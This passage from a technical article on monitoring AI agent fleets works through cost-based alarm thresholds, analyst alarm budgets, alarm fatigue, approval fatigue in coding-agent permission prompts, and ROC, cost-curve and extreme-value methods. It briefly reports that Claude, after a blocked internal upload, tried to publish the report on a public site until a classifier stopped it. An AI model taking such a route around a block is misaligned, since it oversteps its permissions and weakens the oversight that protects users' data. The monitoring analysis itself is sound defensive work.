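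The damage cost is the base damage multiplied by the importance of the target. A denial-of-service attack has a base damage of 30, so its damage cost is 150 against a firewall, which has an importance of 5, and 60 against a Unix workstation, which has an importance of 2. The system responds only if the damage cost would exceed the cost of responding. Otherwise it just logs the event, as it would for a probe of a minor machine.

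In a test on held-out DARPA data, ignoring every attack would have cost 38,256 points, and perfect detection with the best choice of responses would have cost 24,046. Six models cost between 27,105 and 28,255 when they responded to every attack they detected, and between 24,646 and 25,776 when they responded only if the expected damage outweighed the cost of responding. The model with the fewest errors didn't have the lowest total cost, since an error on a high-cost attack adds more to the total than an error on a probe. These totals assume that a correct response prevents all the damage, and they depend on the mix of attacks in the data.

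The response rule also assumes that every alarm is correct, which is a serious gap when incidents are rare. If only 1.7% of alarms are correct, a team should compare the response cost with 1.7% of the damage. Lee and colleagues do include a penalty for disrupting legitimate work in their cost of a false alarm. They suggest counting a wrongly cut connection as a denial-of-service attack on the user. This penalty is small when an analyst reads a log and large when software stops an agent mid-job.

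### The alarm budget

Suppose the fleet has four analysts, each with six hours a day for investigations. At 15 minutes an alarm, they can handle 96 a day, which is their alarm budget. The example detector raises 81 a day on average, within that budget. Even if alarms were independent, more than 96 would arrive on about one day in 20. A fault shared by many agents would cause larger peaks.

Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate from 0.70 to 0.80 and the false-positive rate from 0.0004 to 0.01 (also assumptions). The detector catches another 0.2 bad sessions a day, which saves $100,000, and raises another 1,920 alarms, which cost $48,000 to investigate. The lower threshold is better on cost alone, but it produces about 2,000 alarms a day, which would take 84 analysts to read.

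If the team keeps its four analysts and they pick 96 of the 2,000 alarms at random, they will find a real incident about once every 13 days. At the old threshold, they had 1.4 real alarms a day to review. False alarms cause misses by crowding out real ones, even if no analyst gets tired. In practice, the overload can be far worse. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one security operations centre (a company's monitoring team, or SOC) over four years, or about 79,000 a day.

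Reading the alarms in order of suspicion avoids random losses. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues propose in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) that analysts start with the riskiest alert and work down until their time runs out, because a fixed threshold usually produces too many alerts or too few. Their ranking uses simple signs, such as several different rules firing on one machine within a short time. Across eight datasets, it achieved an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the severity label on each rule. Most of the data came from testbeds, with only one real company network. Ranking also leaves some alarms waiting in a queue, which gives incidents more time to do damage and raises R. AUROC doesn't measure this effect.

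The team can read only 96 of the 2,000 alarms worth reading each day, so another analyst would save more than they cost. An analyst costs $600 a day and reads 24 alarms. Reading the extra alarms at the lower threshold averts an average of $52 in losses per alarm, so reading 24 of them averts about $1,250. A fifth analyst would probably avert more, because the team would start with the most suspicious of the unread alarms. Stopping one additional $500,000 incident every 833 working days would cover the analyst's daily cost.

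This case for hiring depends heavily on the assumed loss. If a missed incident costs $50,000, each extra alarm costs $25 to read but prevents only about $5 in losses on average, so the company should keep the higher threshold and its four analysts. The two choices break even at a loss of about $240,000 per miss.

### Alarm fatigue

The calculation so far assumes that an analyst who reads an alarm always recognises a real incident. Alarm fatigue is the decline in attention and judgment that comes with too many alarms, most of them false. If it is strong enough, lowering the threshold can increase misses even when the team reads every alarm.

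The best-known case is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware, and Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who ignored it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) uses this case to introduce a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21, from seven SOCs. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the tool, but one case cannot show how often distrust leads to a miss.

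The 99% in the paper's title comes from an analyst who said in an interview that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." That is an impression of one workplace, and other answers varied widely. One survey participant found one real threat in every 100 alerts, and another found 50 in every 200. Of the 20 survey participants, 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming and four disagreed. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem.

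Alahmadi and colleagues think a loose definition explains part of this conflict. Many alarms that analysts call false are "benign triggers", meaning the detector worked as designed but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off an alarm for the database command "drop table". When an agent causes such an alarm, a record of its assigned task would let an analyst dismiss it in seconds, which lowers c. The interviews were mostly with people at British security companies, and they show what analysts believe about their work, not how much analysts miss.

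*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) had 51 participants, recruited partly from university computing courses, judge simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86%. The second group took 40% longer, and its median precision was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the first. But the median share of real alarms recognised was about 85% in both groups. The means were 78% and 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

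This result is evidence against the claim that more false alarms always mean more misses. It doesn't show whether false alarms increase misses in a fleet of agents, where about 98% of alarms are false. Each person in the 86% group saw only seven real alarms, in a session of less than an hour. The paper also cites an earlier email experiment in which detection got worse only when 99% of the messages were harmless, so the effect may appear mainly when real incidents are very rare.

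Trained analysts also make mistakes on ordinary alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed six cases from a real SOC to 12 of its full-time analysts. The analysts classified 83% correctly as true or false alarms, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. If the fleet's analysts recognised 83% of real incidents, investigating a real incident would avert $415,000 on average, and the break-even probability would rise only slightly, to 1 in 16,600. A decline in accuracy as alarms increase matters more. The lower threshold in the example raises the detection rate from 0.70 to 0.80, but if the analysts' accuracy falls from 83% to below 73%, the team stops fewer incidents than before.

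### When people approve an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask their user for permission before they run a command, which makes the user a kind of alarm analyst. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that asks five times and one that asks hundreds of times. It argues that a user tired by 300 harmless requests will approve a malicious one too, so the safeguard that asks more often can protect less.

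The largest test of this idea comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study, published in August, with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which can approve or block commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

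Anthropic sells Claude Code with this classifier and published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not which behaviour was under study, and this may have made them more careful than usual. But they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, which may have made them less careful. Those who saw the dangerous command late may have differed from those who saw it early, so fatigue is a likely but unproven cause of the decline. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure the classifier's false-positive rate.

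These weaknesses can't easily explain away a gap of 75 percentage points, but the gap on real projects may differ. Other evidence supports at least the direction of the gap. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

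Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often and give more context. Many of the 97% were presumably harmless commands that deserved approval, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Still, asking fewer and better questions seems more promising than telling users to concentrate. One way to ask fewer questions is to confine an agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, and warns that it works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

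### A ladder of responses

Software can also respond to a suspicious session before any analyst sees it. From mildest to strongest, the responses are logging more detail, slowing the agent down, asking its user, blocking one action, and suspending the agent. A stronger response prevents more damage but costs more when the session is harmless, so each response needs its own threshold. The costs below are assumptions. The $70,000 for asking a user is 14% of the $500,000 loss, close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked.

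| Response | Cost if the session is harmless | Loss averted if it is bad | Probability above which it beats the response before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log more detail | Almost nothing | None directly | Any |
| Slow the agent down | $1 | $50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Ask the user | $2 | $70,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Block the action | $100 | $400,000 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Suspend the agent | $1,000 | $500,000 | 1 in 110 |

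Each threshold is the additional cost of a response divided by the additional loss it averts. Compared with doing nothing, suspending an agent is worthwhile when the probability of a real incident is above 1 in 500. But blocking already averts $400,000 for $100. Suspension costs another $900 and averts the remaining $100,000, so it is better than blocking only when the probability is above about 1 in 110.

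With these numbers, an average alarm from the example detector, which has a 1 in 58 chance of being real, justifies suspending the agent, and 80 wrong suspensions a day across the fleet would be acceptable. If the average loss is $5,000, most thresholds rise about a hundredfold, and the same alarm justifies asking the user but not blocking anything. This may be why companies distrust automatic responses. Target's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had switched that function off, and Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs avoid automatic decisions that might disrupt the business.

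The loss averted by each response also depends on how people and agents react to it. If users see so many requests that they stop only 5% of bad actions, asking averts $25,000, less than slowing the agent down does. Users may also lack the facts to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie outside the action itself. An agent may respond to a block by trying another route. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it. Repeated blocks are therefore a reason to escalate. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

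### When the loss is unknown or has no limit

A team that can't estimate the loss from a miss can work backwards from the break-even formula. If the least suspicious alarm the team reads has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a real incident, the company is acting as if a miss would cost no more than about $50,000, which is $25 divided by 1/2,000. Managers may find it easier to decide whether a miss would cost more than $50,000 than to name a figure. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar approach for relative scales, which is to decide first which attacks don't deserve a response and then set the points so that the formula gives the same result.

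If the loss from a missed incident remains uncertain, the team can calculate a threshold for losses of $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. If all three thresholds would raise more alarms than the team can read, its current threshold depends on how many it can read rather than on the exact loss, though the loss still affects whether to hire more people to read alarms.

The formula stops being useful when a loss has no plausible upper limit. As D grows, the break-even probability approaches zero, and following the rule would mean investigating every session. The team then has to decide how many alarms it can handle and catch as many incidents as possible within that limit. It can also limit the loss directly, for example by giving an agent a payment account that holds only $1,000.

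For actions that no budget can make safe, a rule that ignores the score is better than a very low threshold. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions, even though its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. That advice makes most sense if these reviews are rare enough to do carefully.

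## Choosing an operating point on a detector's curve

Once a team has estimated its costs, it can compare its detector's thresholds. Suppose the example fleet's detector has four usable thresholds, from A (the strictest) to D (the loosest). At C, it performs the same as the example detector in the earlier sections. At D, it has the same false-positive rate as at the lower threshold considered there, but a higher detection rate of 0.92. All the error rates are assumptions, and each investigation again costs $25.

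| Point | False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision | Daily cost if a miss costs $500,000 | Daily cost if a miss costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 | 23% | $700,100 | $70,100 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.55 | 20 | 1.10 | 5.2% | $450,500 | $45,500 |
| C | 0.0004 | 0.70 | 80 | 1.40 | 1.7% | $302,000 | $32,000 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.92 | 2,000 | 1.84 | 0.09% | $130,000 | $58,000 |

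A team that wants at least 20% of its alarms to be real has to choose point A. If the team can read 96 alarms a day, it can go as far as point C, which raises 81. The cheapest point is D if a miss costs $500,000, but C if it costs $50,000. The right choice depends on which rule the team uses, and each rule requires different knowledge.

### Limiting the false-positive rate

The Neyman–Pearson rule sets a maximum false-positive rate and then maximises the detection rate within that limit. An alarm budget works in nearly the same way. If the fleet's team reserves two of its 96 daily alarms for the two real incidents, that leaves 94 for false alarms among 199,998 harmless sessions, a maximum false-positive rate of 0.00047. A, B and C are all within this limit, and C detects the most.

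The rule is useful because it requires neither a base rate nor a cost. On a single detector's curve, the team doesn't need to know the detection rates either, because a looser threshold never detects less. It can measure false-positive rates on its own harmless traffic and choose the loosest threshold within the false-positive limit, even if it has never recorded a real incident.

Neyman and Pearson also proved that ranking cases by their likelihood ratio gives the highest possible detection rate at a given false-positive rate. An anomaly detector ranks sessions by their distance from normal traffic, which may give a different order. So although C is the best of this detector's thresholds within the limit, another detector could do better on the same traffic.

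The rule's weakness is that the chosen operating point depends entirely on the limit. DARPA's old goal of 0.1% would lead to C and a limit of 1% to D, and the rule doesn't show which limit is better. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) argue against judging a detector by its false alarm rate or its distance from a goal, because neither measure includes the cost of a miss.

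### The slope at which to stop

The cost rule selects the point with the lowest expected cost. We use L for the loss from a missed incident, which was D in the earlier cost table, to avoid confusion with point D. We again assume that alarms come before any damage.

Moving to a looser threshold raises the false-positive rate by Δf and the detection rate by Δd. Among N sessions, this adds N(1 − p)Δf false alarms, which cost c each. It also catches NpΔd more incidents, each of which saves L − c, the loss minus the cost of the investigation. The move saves money when

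pΔd(L − c) > (1 − p)Δf × c

Dividing both sides by pΔf(L − c) gives

Δd/Δf > (1 − p)/p × c/(L − c)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve between the two points. The right side is the critical slope, at which a team should stop lowering the threshold. For the fleet, the critical slope is about 5 (99,999 × 25/499,975) if a miss costs $500,000 and about 50 if a miss costs $50,000.

| Move | Slope | The move saves money if a miss costs more than |
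|---|---|---|
| From no detector to A | 30,000 | $108 |
| From A to B | 2,800 | $925 |
| From B to C | 500 | $5,000 |
| From C to D | 23 | $109,000 |
| From D to investigating every session | 0.08 | $31 million |

The slope from C to D is 23. The move is worthwhile at a loss of $500,000, which requires a slope above 5, but not at a loss of $50,000, which requires a slope above 50.

C is the cheapest of the four points for any loss per miss between about $5,000 and $109,000, so the team doesn't need a precise estimate. It also doesn't need to estimate the base rate and the loss separately, since only their product matters much. C is cheapest if the fleet would lose between about $10,000 and $218,000 a day without a detector. The earlier cost calculation suggested that $500,000 was too high for an average miss, which also favours C over D.

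The slopes in the table fall from row to row. A point that breaks this pattern lies below the straight line between its neighbours and is never the best operating point. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) note in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that a detector can reach any point on such a line by switching at random between the neighbours' two thresholds, which would be better than using the point below the line.

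The cost rule assumes that the company can buy as many investigations as it needs at $25 each, but the fleet's four analysts can't keep up with the alarms at point D. Cárdenas and colleagues suggest raising the cost of a false alarm in the formula when operators get more alarms than they can handle. If a miss costs $500,000, the fleet's cheapest point changes from D to C once the formula uses about $115 per investigation instead of $25. If the cost has to be raised so far that raising no alarms is cheapest, they conclude that the organisation should stop using the detector, replace it or hire more people.

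### Gaffney and Ulvila's expected cost

Gaffney and Ulvila introduced a similar cost analysis to intrusion detection in 2001, and the 2003 paper restates it. They also allow for the possibility that the best decision is to ignore the detector. Let r be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per session, in units of one false alarm, is then

min{rp(1 − d), (1 − p)(1 − f)} + min{rpd, (1 − p)f}

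The first term covers sessions that raise no alarm. The team can ignore them all and bear the cost of missed incidents, or investigate them all and bear the cost of investigating harmless sessions. The second term covers sessions that raise an alarm, which the team can ignore or respond to. In each case, the team chooses the option with the lower cost. This version assigns no cost to correct responses.

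Ulvila and Gaffney applied the formula to a curve similar to that of a Columbia University detector in the 1998 DARPA evaluation, which had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, a base rate of 0.0000652. With r set at 500, the best of five points had a false-positive rate of 0.00015 and a detection rate of 0.72. Misses contribute 500 × 0.0000652 × 0.28, or 0.0091, to the expected loss per session, and false alarms add 0.00015, for a total of about 0.009. They also calculated that the detector is useful only at base rates between 0.000000067 and 0.0071. Below that range, ignoring every alarm gives the lowest expected loss, and above it, treating every session as an intrusion does.

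Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, object that r is subjective and that a poor choice of r makes the result meaningless. If r is below about f/(pd), the expected cost is rp, whatever the detector's error rates are. For the fleet at point C, this happens when r is below 57, which means a miss costs less than about $1,400. But this result seems correct, because alarms at that threshold are then not worth reading.

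Their stronger objection is that the relative cost of false alarms and misses may change with the number of each, while the formula keeps r constant. The 2,000th false alarm of a day may well do more harm than the first because it delays the investigation of a real incident.

### A precision floor

A team can also require that at least a share t of its alarms be real. In terms of the likelihood ratio d/f, the earlier formula for a chosen precision becomes

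d/f ≥ (1 − p)/p × t/(1 − t)

For the fleet and a precision floor of 20%, the right side is 99,999 × 0.25, or about 25,000. Only A meets the floor, since the ratio d/f is 30,000 at A, 5,500 at B and 1,750 at C. Cárdenas and colleagues show that points of equal precision lie on a straight line through the lower left corner of the ROC plot, so the floor excludes every point below the line for 20% precision.

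A precision floor makes sense where analysts would stop trusting a detector whose alarms are nearly always false, or where software suspends agents without human approval. But precision alone is a poor goal because, as Cárdenas and colleagues point out, it is highest when the false-positive rate approaches zero, even if the detection rate also approaches zero. Operating at point A instead of point C saves the fleet's team about $1,970 a day in investigations, but if a miss costs $50,000, the additional misses cost $40,000 a day.

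A small change in harmless traffic can also push precision below the floor. Suppose a software update makes one more harmless session in 10,000 raise an alarm, adding 20 false alarms a day. Precision at A drops from 23% to less than 3%, and none of the four points then meets the floor. At C, the same change lowers precision only from 1.7% to 1.4%.

### When the base rate is unknown

The minimax choice is the point with the lowest worst-case expected cost. Every point costs more as incidents become more common, so the worst case for the fleet is the top of its range of base rates, 1 in 10,000, or 20 bad sessions a day. At that rate, if a miss costs $50,000, C would cost about $302,000 a day and D about $130,000, so the minimax choice is D.

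The rule requires only the top of the range, but the result depends heavily on where a team sets it. With no upper limit, the worst case is that every session is bad, and the team would have to investigate everything under the rule. At the best estimate of two bad sessions a day, D costs $26,000 a day more than C, while at the top of the range it saves $172,000 a day. If these are the only two possibilities, D is cheaper on average when the chance of the higher base rate is more than about 13%.

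Cárdenas and colleagues favour the worst case because an intruder can change the numbers by attacking more often, sending harmless packets that trigger alarms, or disguising an attack. This argument applies to a hijacked agent, but less to a runaway loop, because nobody is choosing the worst moment for it.

In one of their examples, nodes in a wireless network watch whether their neighbours forward messages. A watcher raises an alarm for 50% of the neighbours that behave well and 75% of those that drop messages. If it acts on every alarm, it can be wrong up to 50% of the time, depending on how often the neighbours misbehave. If it ignores one alarm in five at random, it is wrong 40% of the time however often they misbehave, because its false-positive rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% and its false-negative rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40%. This works because the two errors are equally harmful in the example,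 which is not true for the fleet.

Their other test is closer to the fleet's situation. They built a simple detector of buffer overflows, attacks that give a program more input than it has room for. The detector raised an alarm when a program's input was longer than a threshold. In two weeks of the 1998 DARPA data, with 13 attacks among 81,108 program runs, the threshold with the lowest expected cost was 399, which caught every attack at an expected cost of 0.028 per run. In another three weeks of the data, the same threshold cost 0.069 per run, about two and a half times as much, because some ordinary programs also ran with long inputs and more attacks escaped detection.

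Cárdenas and colleagues then chose the threshold again, this time assuming that 10% of attacks would escape detection and that new harmless behaviour would raise extra false alarms. This led to a much higher threshold, which the paper gives as 799 in one place and 773 in another. Its predicted worst cost was 0.052 per run, and its actual cost in the other three weeks was 0.027. The paper explains what went wrong in those weeks before it introduces the new assumptions, so hindsight may have helped, and 13 attacks is a small sample. Still, the test shows that the best threshold on one set of data can be a poor choice for another.

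A team can do the same for the fleet. If a miss costs $50,000, 10% of previously detected incidents now escape, and one more harmless session in every 10,000 raises an alarm, C is still the cheapest of the four points, at about $39,500 a day.

### Measuring information instead of cost

Gu and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's estimate of costs. Their intrusion detection capability, or C_ID, is the share of the uncertainty about whether a session is bad that the detector's verdict removes:

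C_ID = I(X;Y)/H(X)

X is the truth about a session and Y is the verdict. H(X) is the entropy, a measure of the uncertainty before the verdict:

H(X) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

I(X;Y) is the mutual information, which is the amount by which the verdict reduces that uncertainty on average. If a is the alarm rate, pd + (1 − p)f, then

I(X;Y) = pd log₂(d/a) + p(1 − d) log₂((1 − d)/(1 − a)) + (1 − p)f log₂(f/a) + (1 − p)(1 − f) log₂((1 − f)/(1 − a))

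C_ID ranges from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. At the fleet's point C, the mutual information is 0.0000701 bits and the entropy is 0.0001805 bits, so C_ID is 0.39. It is 0.22 at A, 0.35 at B and 0.32 at D. A team maximising C_ID would therefore choose C, and it needs only the base rate and the two error rates to do so.

Cárdenas and colleagues show that this measure has costs built in, because maximising C_ID is the same as minimising an expected cost in which each outcome costs −log Pr(truth | verdict). At the fleet's point C, these costs make a miss about 500 times as expensive as a false alarm, or $12,500 if a false alarm costs $25. Nobody chose that ratio, and it changes with the base rate and the operating point. Cárdenas and colleagues also complain that operators can't easily relate a reduction in uncertainty to anything they care about.

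Gu and colleagues tested PAYL, which looks for unusual byte patterns in packets, and Snort, a signature detector, on six hours of campus web traffic with added attacks. The base rate was about 1 in 98,000 packets, close to the fleet's base rate per session. At its best threshold, PAYL caught 10.6% of attack packets with a false-positive rate of 0.0007. Snort caught 1.2% with a false-positive rate of 0.00000067. The attacks were generated to evade Snort, which may explain its low detection rate.

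Gu and colleagues concluded that PAYL performed better than Snort on this data because its C_ID was higher (0.033 versus 0.008). But their figures also imply that about 15% of Snort's alarms were real, compared with 0.15% of PAYL's, so a team with few analysts might reasonably prefer Snort.

Gu and colleagues recommend C_ID mainly for companies that have no good model of their risks, not as a replacement for cost analysis. Where a company has such a model, they suggest adding weights for costs. For the fleet, C_ID is a useful check on the choice of C, but the alarm budget and the range of losses are better reasons for that choice.

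### Curves for uncertain conditions

Cárdenas and colleagues' intrusion detection operating characteristic (IDOC) shows how the choice of operating point changes with the base rate. It plots the detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. The table lists the points of three such curves for the fleet.

| Point | Detection rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | Precision at 1 in 100,000 | Precision at 1 in 1,000,000 |
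|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 75% | 23% | 2.9% |
| B | 0.55 | 35% | 5.2% | 0.55% |
| C | 0.70 | 15% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| D | 0.92 | 0.91% | 0.09% | 0.009% |

B also meets the 20% floor if incidents are ten times as common as the team believes, but even A fails to meet it if they are ten times as rare. Such a table is easier to read than a ROC curve, because few people can judge by eye whether a false-positive rate of 0.001 is much better than one of 0.005. An IDOC requires a range of base rates but no costs, so it can't show which point costs least. It can also mislead if the underlying error rates change. Cárdenas and colleagues found that the IDOC curves from the good weeks of their buffer-overflow test gave "a false sense of confidence".

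Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, plot the expected cost directly. In the simplest version, both errors cost the same, the horizontal axis is the base rate, and the vertical axis is the error rate. Each operating point becomes a straight line:

error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Each threshold's error rate, plotted against the base rate, is a line that starts at the false-positive rate on the left, where no unit is bad, and ends at the false-negative rate on the right, where every unit is. At any base rate, the best threshold is the one with the lowest line. Drummond and Holte plotted two classifiers of credit applications this way, a single rule and a decision tree. The lines crossed where 44.5% of the applications were positive, with the tree making fewer errors below that share and the single rule making fewer above it.

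A base rate of 1 in 100,000 would be invisible at the left edge of such a plot, but unequal costs spread the picture out. If false alarms cost c and misses cost L, the base rate on the horizontal axis becomes

x = pL / (pL + (1 − p)c)

and the height of each line becomes x(1 − d) + (1 − x)f, the expected cost as a share of the cost of getting everything wrong. For the fleet, x is 0.17 if a miss costs $500,000 and 0.02 if it costs $50,000. The lines for C and D cross at 0.042, so C is cheaper to the left of that value and D to the right. A team that knows only that x is between 0.01 and 0.03 can choose C.

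Cost curves assume that the two error rates stay the same when the base rate changes. That assumption is doubtful for agents, because a new model may cause both more incidents and different ones. Drummond and Holte warn against taking the base rate from the test data. In one well-known DNA dataset, half the examples are positive, but the ratio of positives to negatives in real sequences is more like 1 to 20.

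### Why the area under the ROC curve says little here

The fleet can use only the part of its ROC curve where the false positive rate is at most 0.00047, the budget's limit. That part covers less than 0.05% of the horizontal axis, but the AUROC averages the detection rate over the whole axis. If straight lines join the fleet's four points and the corners, the AUROC is 0.958, and the part up to point C contributes only 0.0002 of that.

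Suppose a second detector's curve runs straight from the lower left corner to D, then to a detection rate of 0.99 at a false-positive rate of 5%, and from there to the upper right corner. Its AUROC is 0.988, higher than the first detector's, but at 80 false alarms a day it catches only 3.7% of bad sessions, compared with 70% for the first. A team that can handle 96 alarms a day would do much better with the first detector, despite its lower AUROC.

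Ulvila and Gaffney reject the area under the curve as a measure of a detector, and Gu and colleagues object that it covers every possible operating point although a team uses only one. Drummond and Holte quote the statisticians Adams and Hand, who wrote in 1999 that a summary over all costs is "worthless" when two curves cross and the relevant costs are known to be on one side of the crossing. Measuring the area under only part of the curve avoids some of this problem. Over false-positive rates up to 0.0004, the first detector's average detection rate is 57% and the second's is 1.8%.

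A common alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate for a single base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead readers when one class is rare, because readers see a low false-positive rate and wrongly conclude that most alarms are real. Point D, for example, with 92% detection and 1% false positives, would be close to the ideal upper left corner of a ROC plot, yet fewer than one in 1,000 of its alarms are real.

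*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the popular view that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is generally better than the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for comparing models when one class is rare. Its argument rests on a theoretical analysis of how each measure responds to a model's mistakes. The paper also warns that the AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. For example, if coding agents cause more incidents than agents that handle payments, a developer could raise the AUPRC by working mainly on coding agents, even if a missed payment fraud costs far more.

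The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly address how people read a plot, while McDermott and colleagues criticise ranking models by a single area under a curve. The example detectors partly support both papers. At the fleet's base rate, the AUPRC is 0.096 for the first detector and 0.0009 for the second, so it ranks them correctly where the AUROC does not. But on a test set in which one session in ten is bad, the AUPRCs are 0.93 and 0.90, and the second detector looks almost as good as the first.

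An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the test set's base rate, and many test sets contain a far higher proportion of incidents than a live fleet's traffic does. For choosing a threshold, a precision-recall plot recalculated for the fleet's base rate is more useful than either area. If there are too few incidents for a reliable plot, the most useful single number is the detection rate at the highest false-positive rate the team can handle.

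## Setting a threshold when almost all the data are normal

Most teams have too few labelled incidents to measure detection rates like those of points A to D, so they set a threshold from normal traffic to limit false alarms. The methods differ in what they assume about the scores of harmless sessions, and those that assume less usually need more data.

### Standard-deviation rules

The simplest method is to set the threshold in standard deviations, as in the earlier upload example. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends this for the running costs of AI agents, suggesting two standard deviations for a warning and three for a critical alert, after two to four weeks of data collection. The guidance covers measures such as token use and tool calls, and is meant to catch waste, not attacks.

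If a measure follows a normal distribution, 2.3% of harmless sessions are more than two standard deviations above the average and 0.135% are more than three. The example fleet would get about 4,550 warnings and 270 critical alerts a day, but its analysts can read only 96. AWS lists four measures to watch, so setting critical alerts on all four could produce up to 1,080 a day. A threshold of 3.35 standard deviations above the average would match point C's false-positive rate of 0.0004.

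Agent activity is often far from normally distributed. A log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the value is normal) with *TraceLab*'s median of 25 tool calls and 99th percentile of 1,438 has a mean of 114, close to the 101 observed. About 0.8% of sessions in such a distribution are more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the rule would raise 1,600 alarms a day instead of the 270 expected from a normal distribution. Collecting more weeks of data would not fix this, because the distribution would have the same shape. Taking logarithms before applying the rule would fix it only if the log-normal distribution also fits the most extreme sessions.

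AWS also suggests starting with fixed multiples, such as three times the baseline rate of tool calls. If a team applied this multiple to calls per session, about 7% of sessions, or 13,000 a day, would exceed the threshold under the same log-normal distribution.

### The empirical quantile

A team can set a threshold without assuming a shape for the score distribution by sorting the scores of past harmless sessions and choosing the score that the desired share of those sessions reach. With 10,000 harmless sessions and a target share of 0.0004, the threshold is the fourth-highest score.

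Four sessions are too few to set an accurate threshold. If the sessions are independent and the scores have no ties, the true false-positive rate of a threshold at the kth-highest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For the fleet, the rate has a 95% chance of being between 0.00011 and 0.00088, or 22 to 175 false alarms a day. Using a full day of traffic (200,000 sessions) narrows the range to 63 to 98 false alarms a day.

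*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses this beta distribution to find a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below a limit with a chosen probability. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.0004, the fleet's team would need to set the threshold at the highest of 10,000 scores, or the 66th-highest of 200,000. With the smaller sample, the team therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which misses more incidents.

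An empirical quantile also can't give a threshold above the highest score in the data. For half of the fleet's alarms to be real, the false alarm rate had to be about 0.000007. At that rate, it takes about 143,000 normal sessions to expect even one score above the threshold.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates how often values will exceed anything seen so far. Engineers faced this problem after a storm flooded the Netherlands in 1953, when they had to decide how high to build dykes against waves larger than any on record. In *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) used the theory to set alarm thresholds.

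Their peaks-over-threshold method first picks a high value t, such as the 98th percentile. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape γ. A positive γ means a heavy tail. After fitting σ and γ to the excesses, the method calculates the threshold that a new value will exceed with probability q:

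z_q ≈ t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/N_t)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of observations and N_t is the number above t. When γ is zero, the formula becomes t − σ ln(qn/N_t).

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 harmless sessions upload more than 20 MB, and that the fitted scale is 5 MB. The threshold then depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape γ | Threshold for q = 0.0004 | Threshold for q = 0.000007 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 MB | 60 MB |
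| 0.2 | 50 MB | 118 MB |
| 0.4 | 67 MB | 309 MB |

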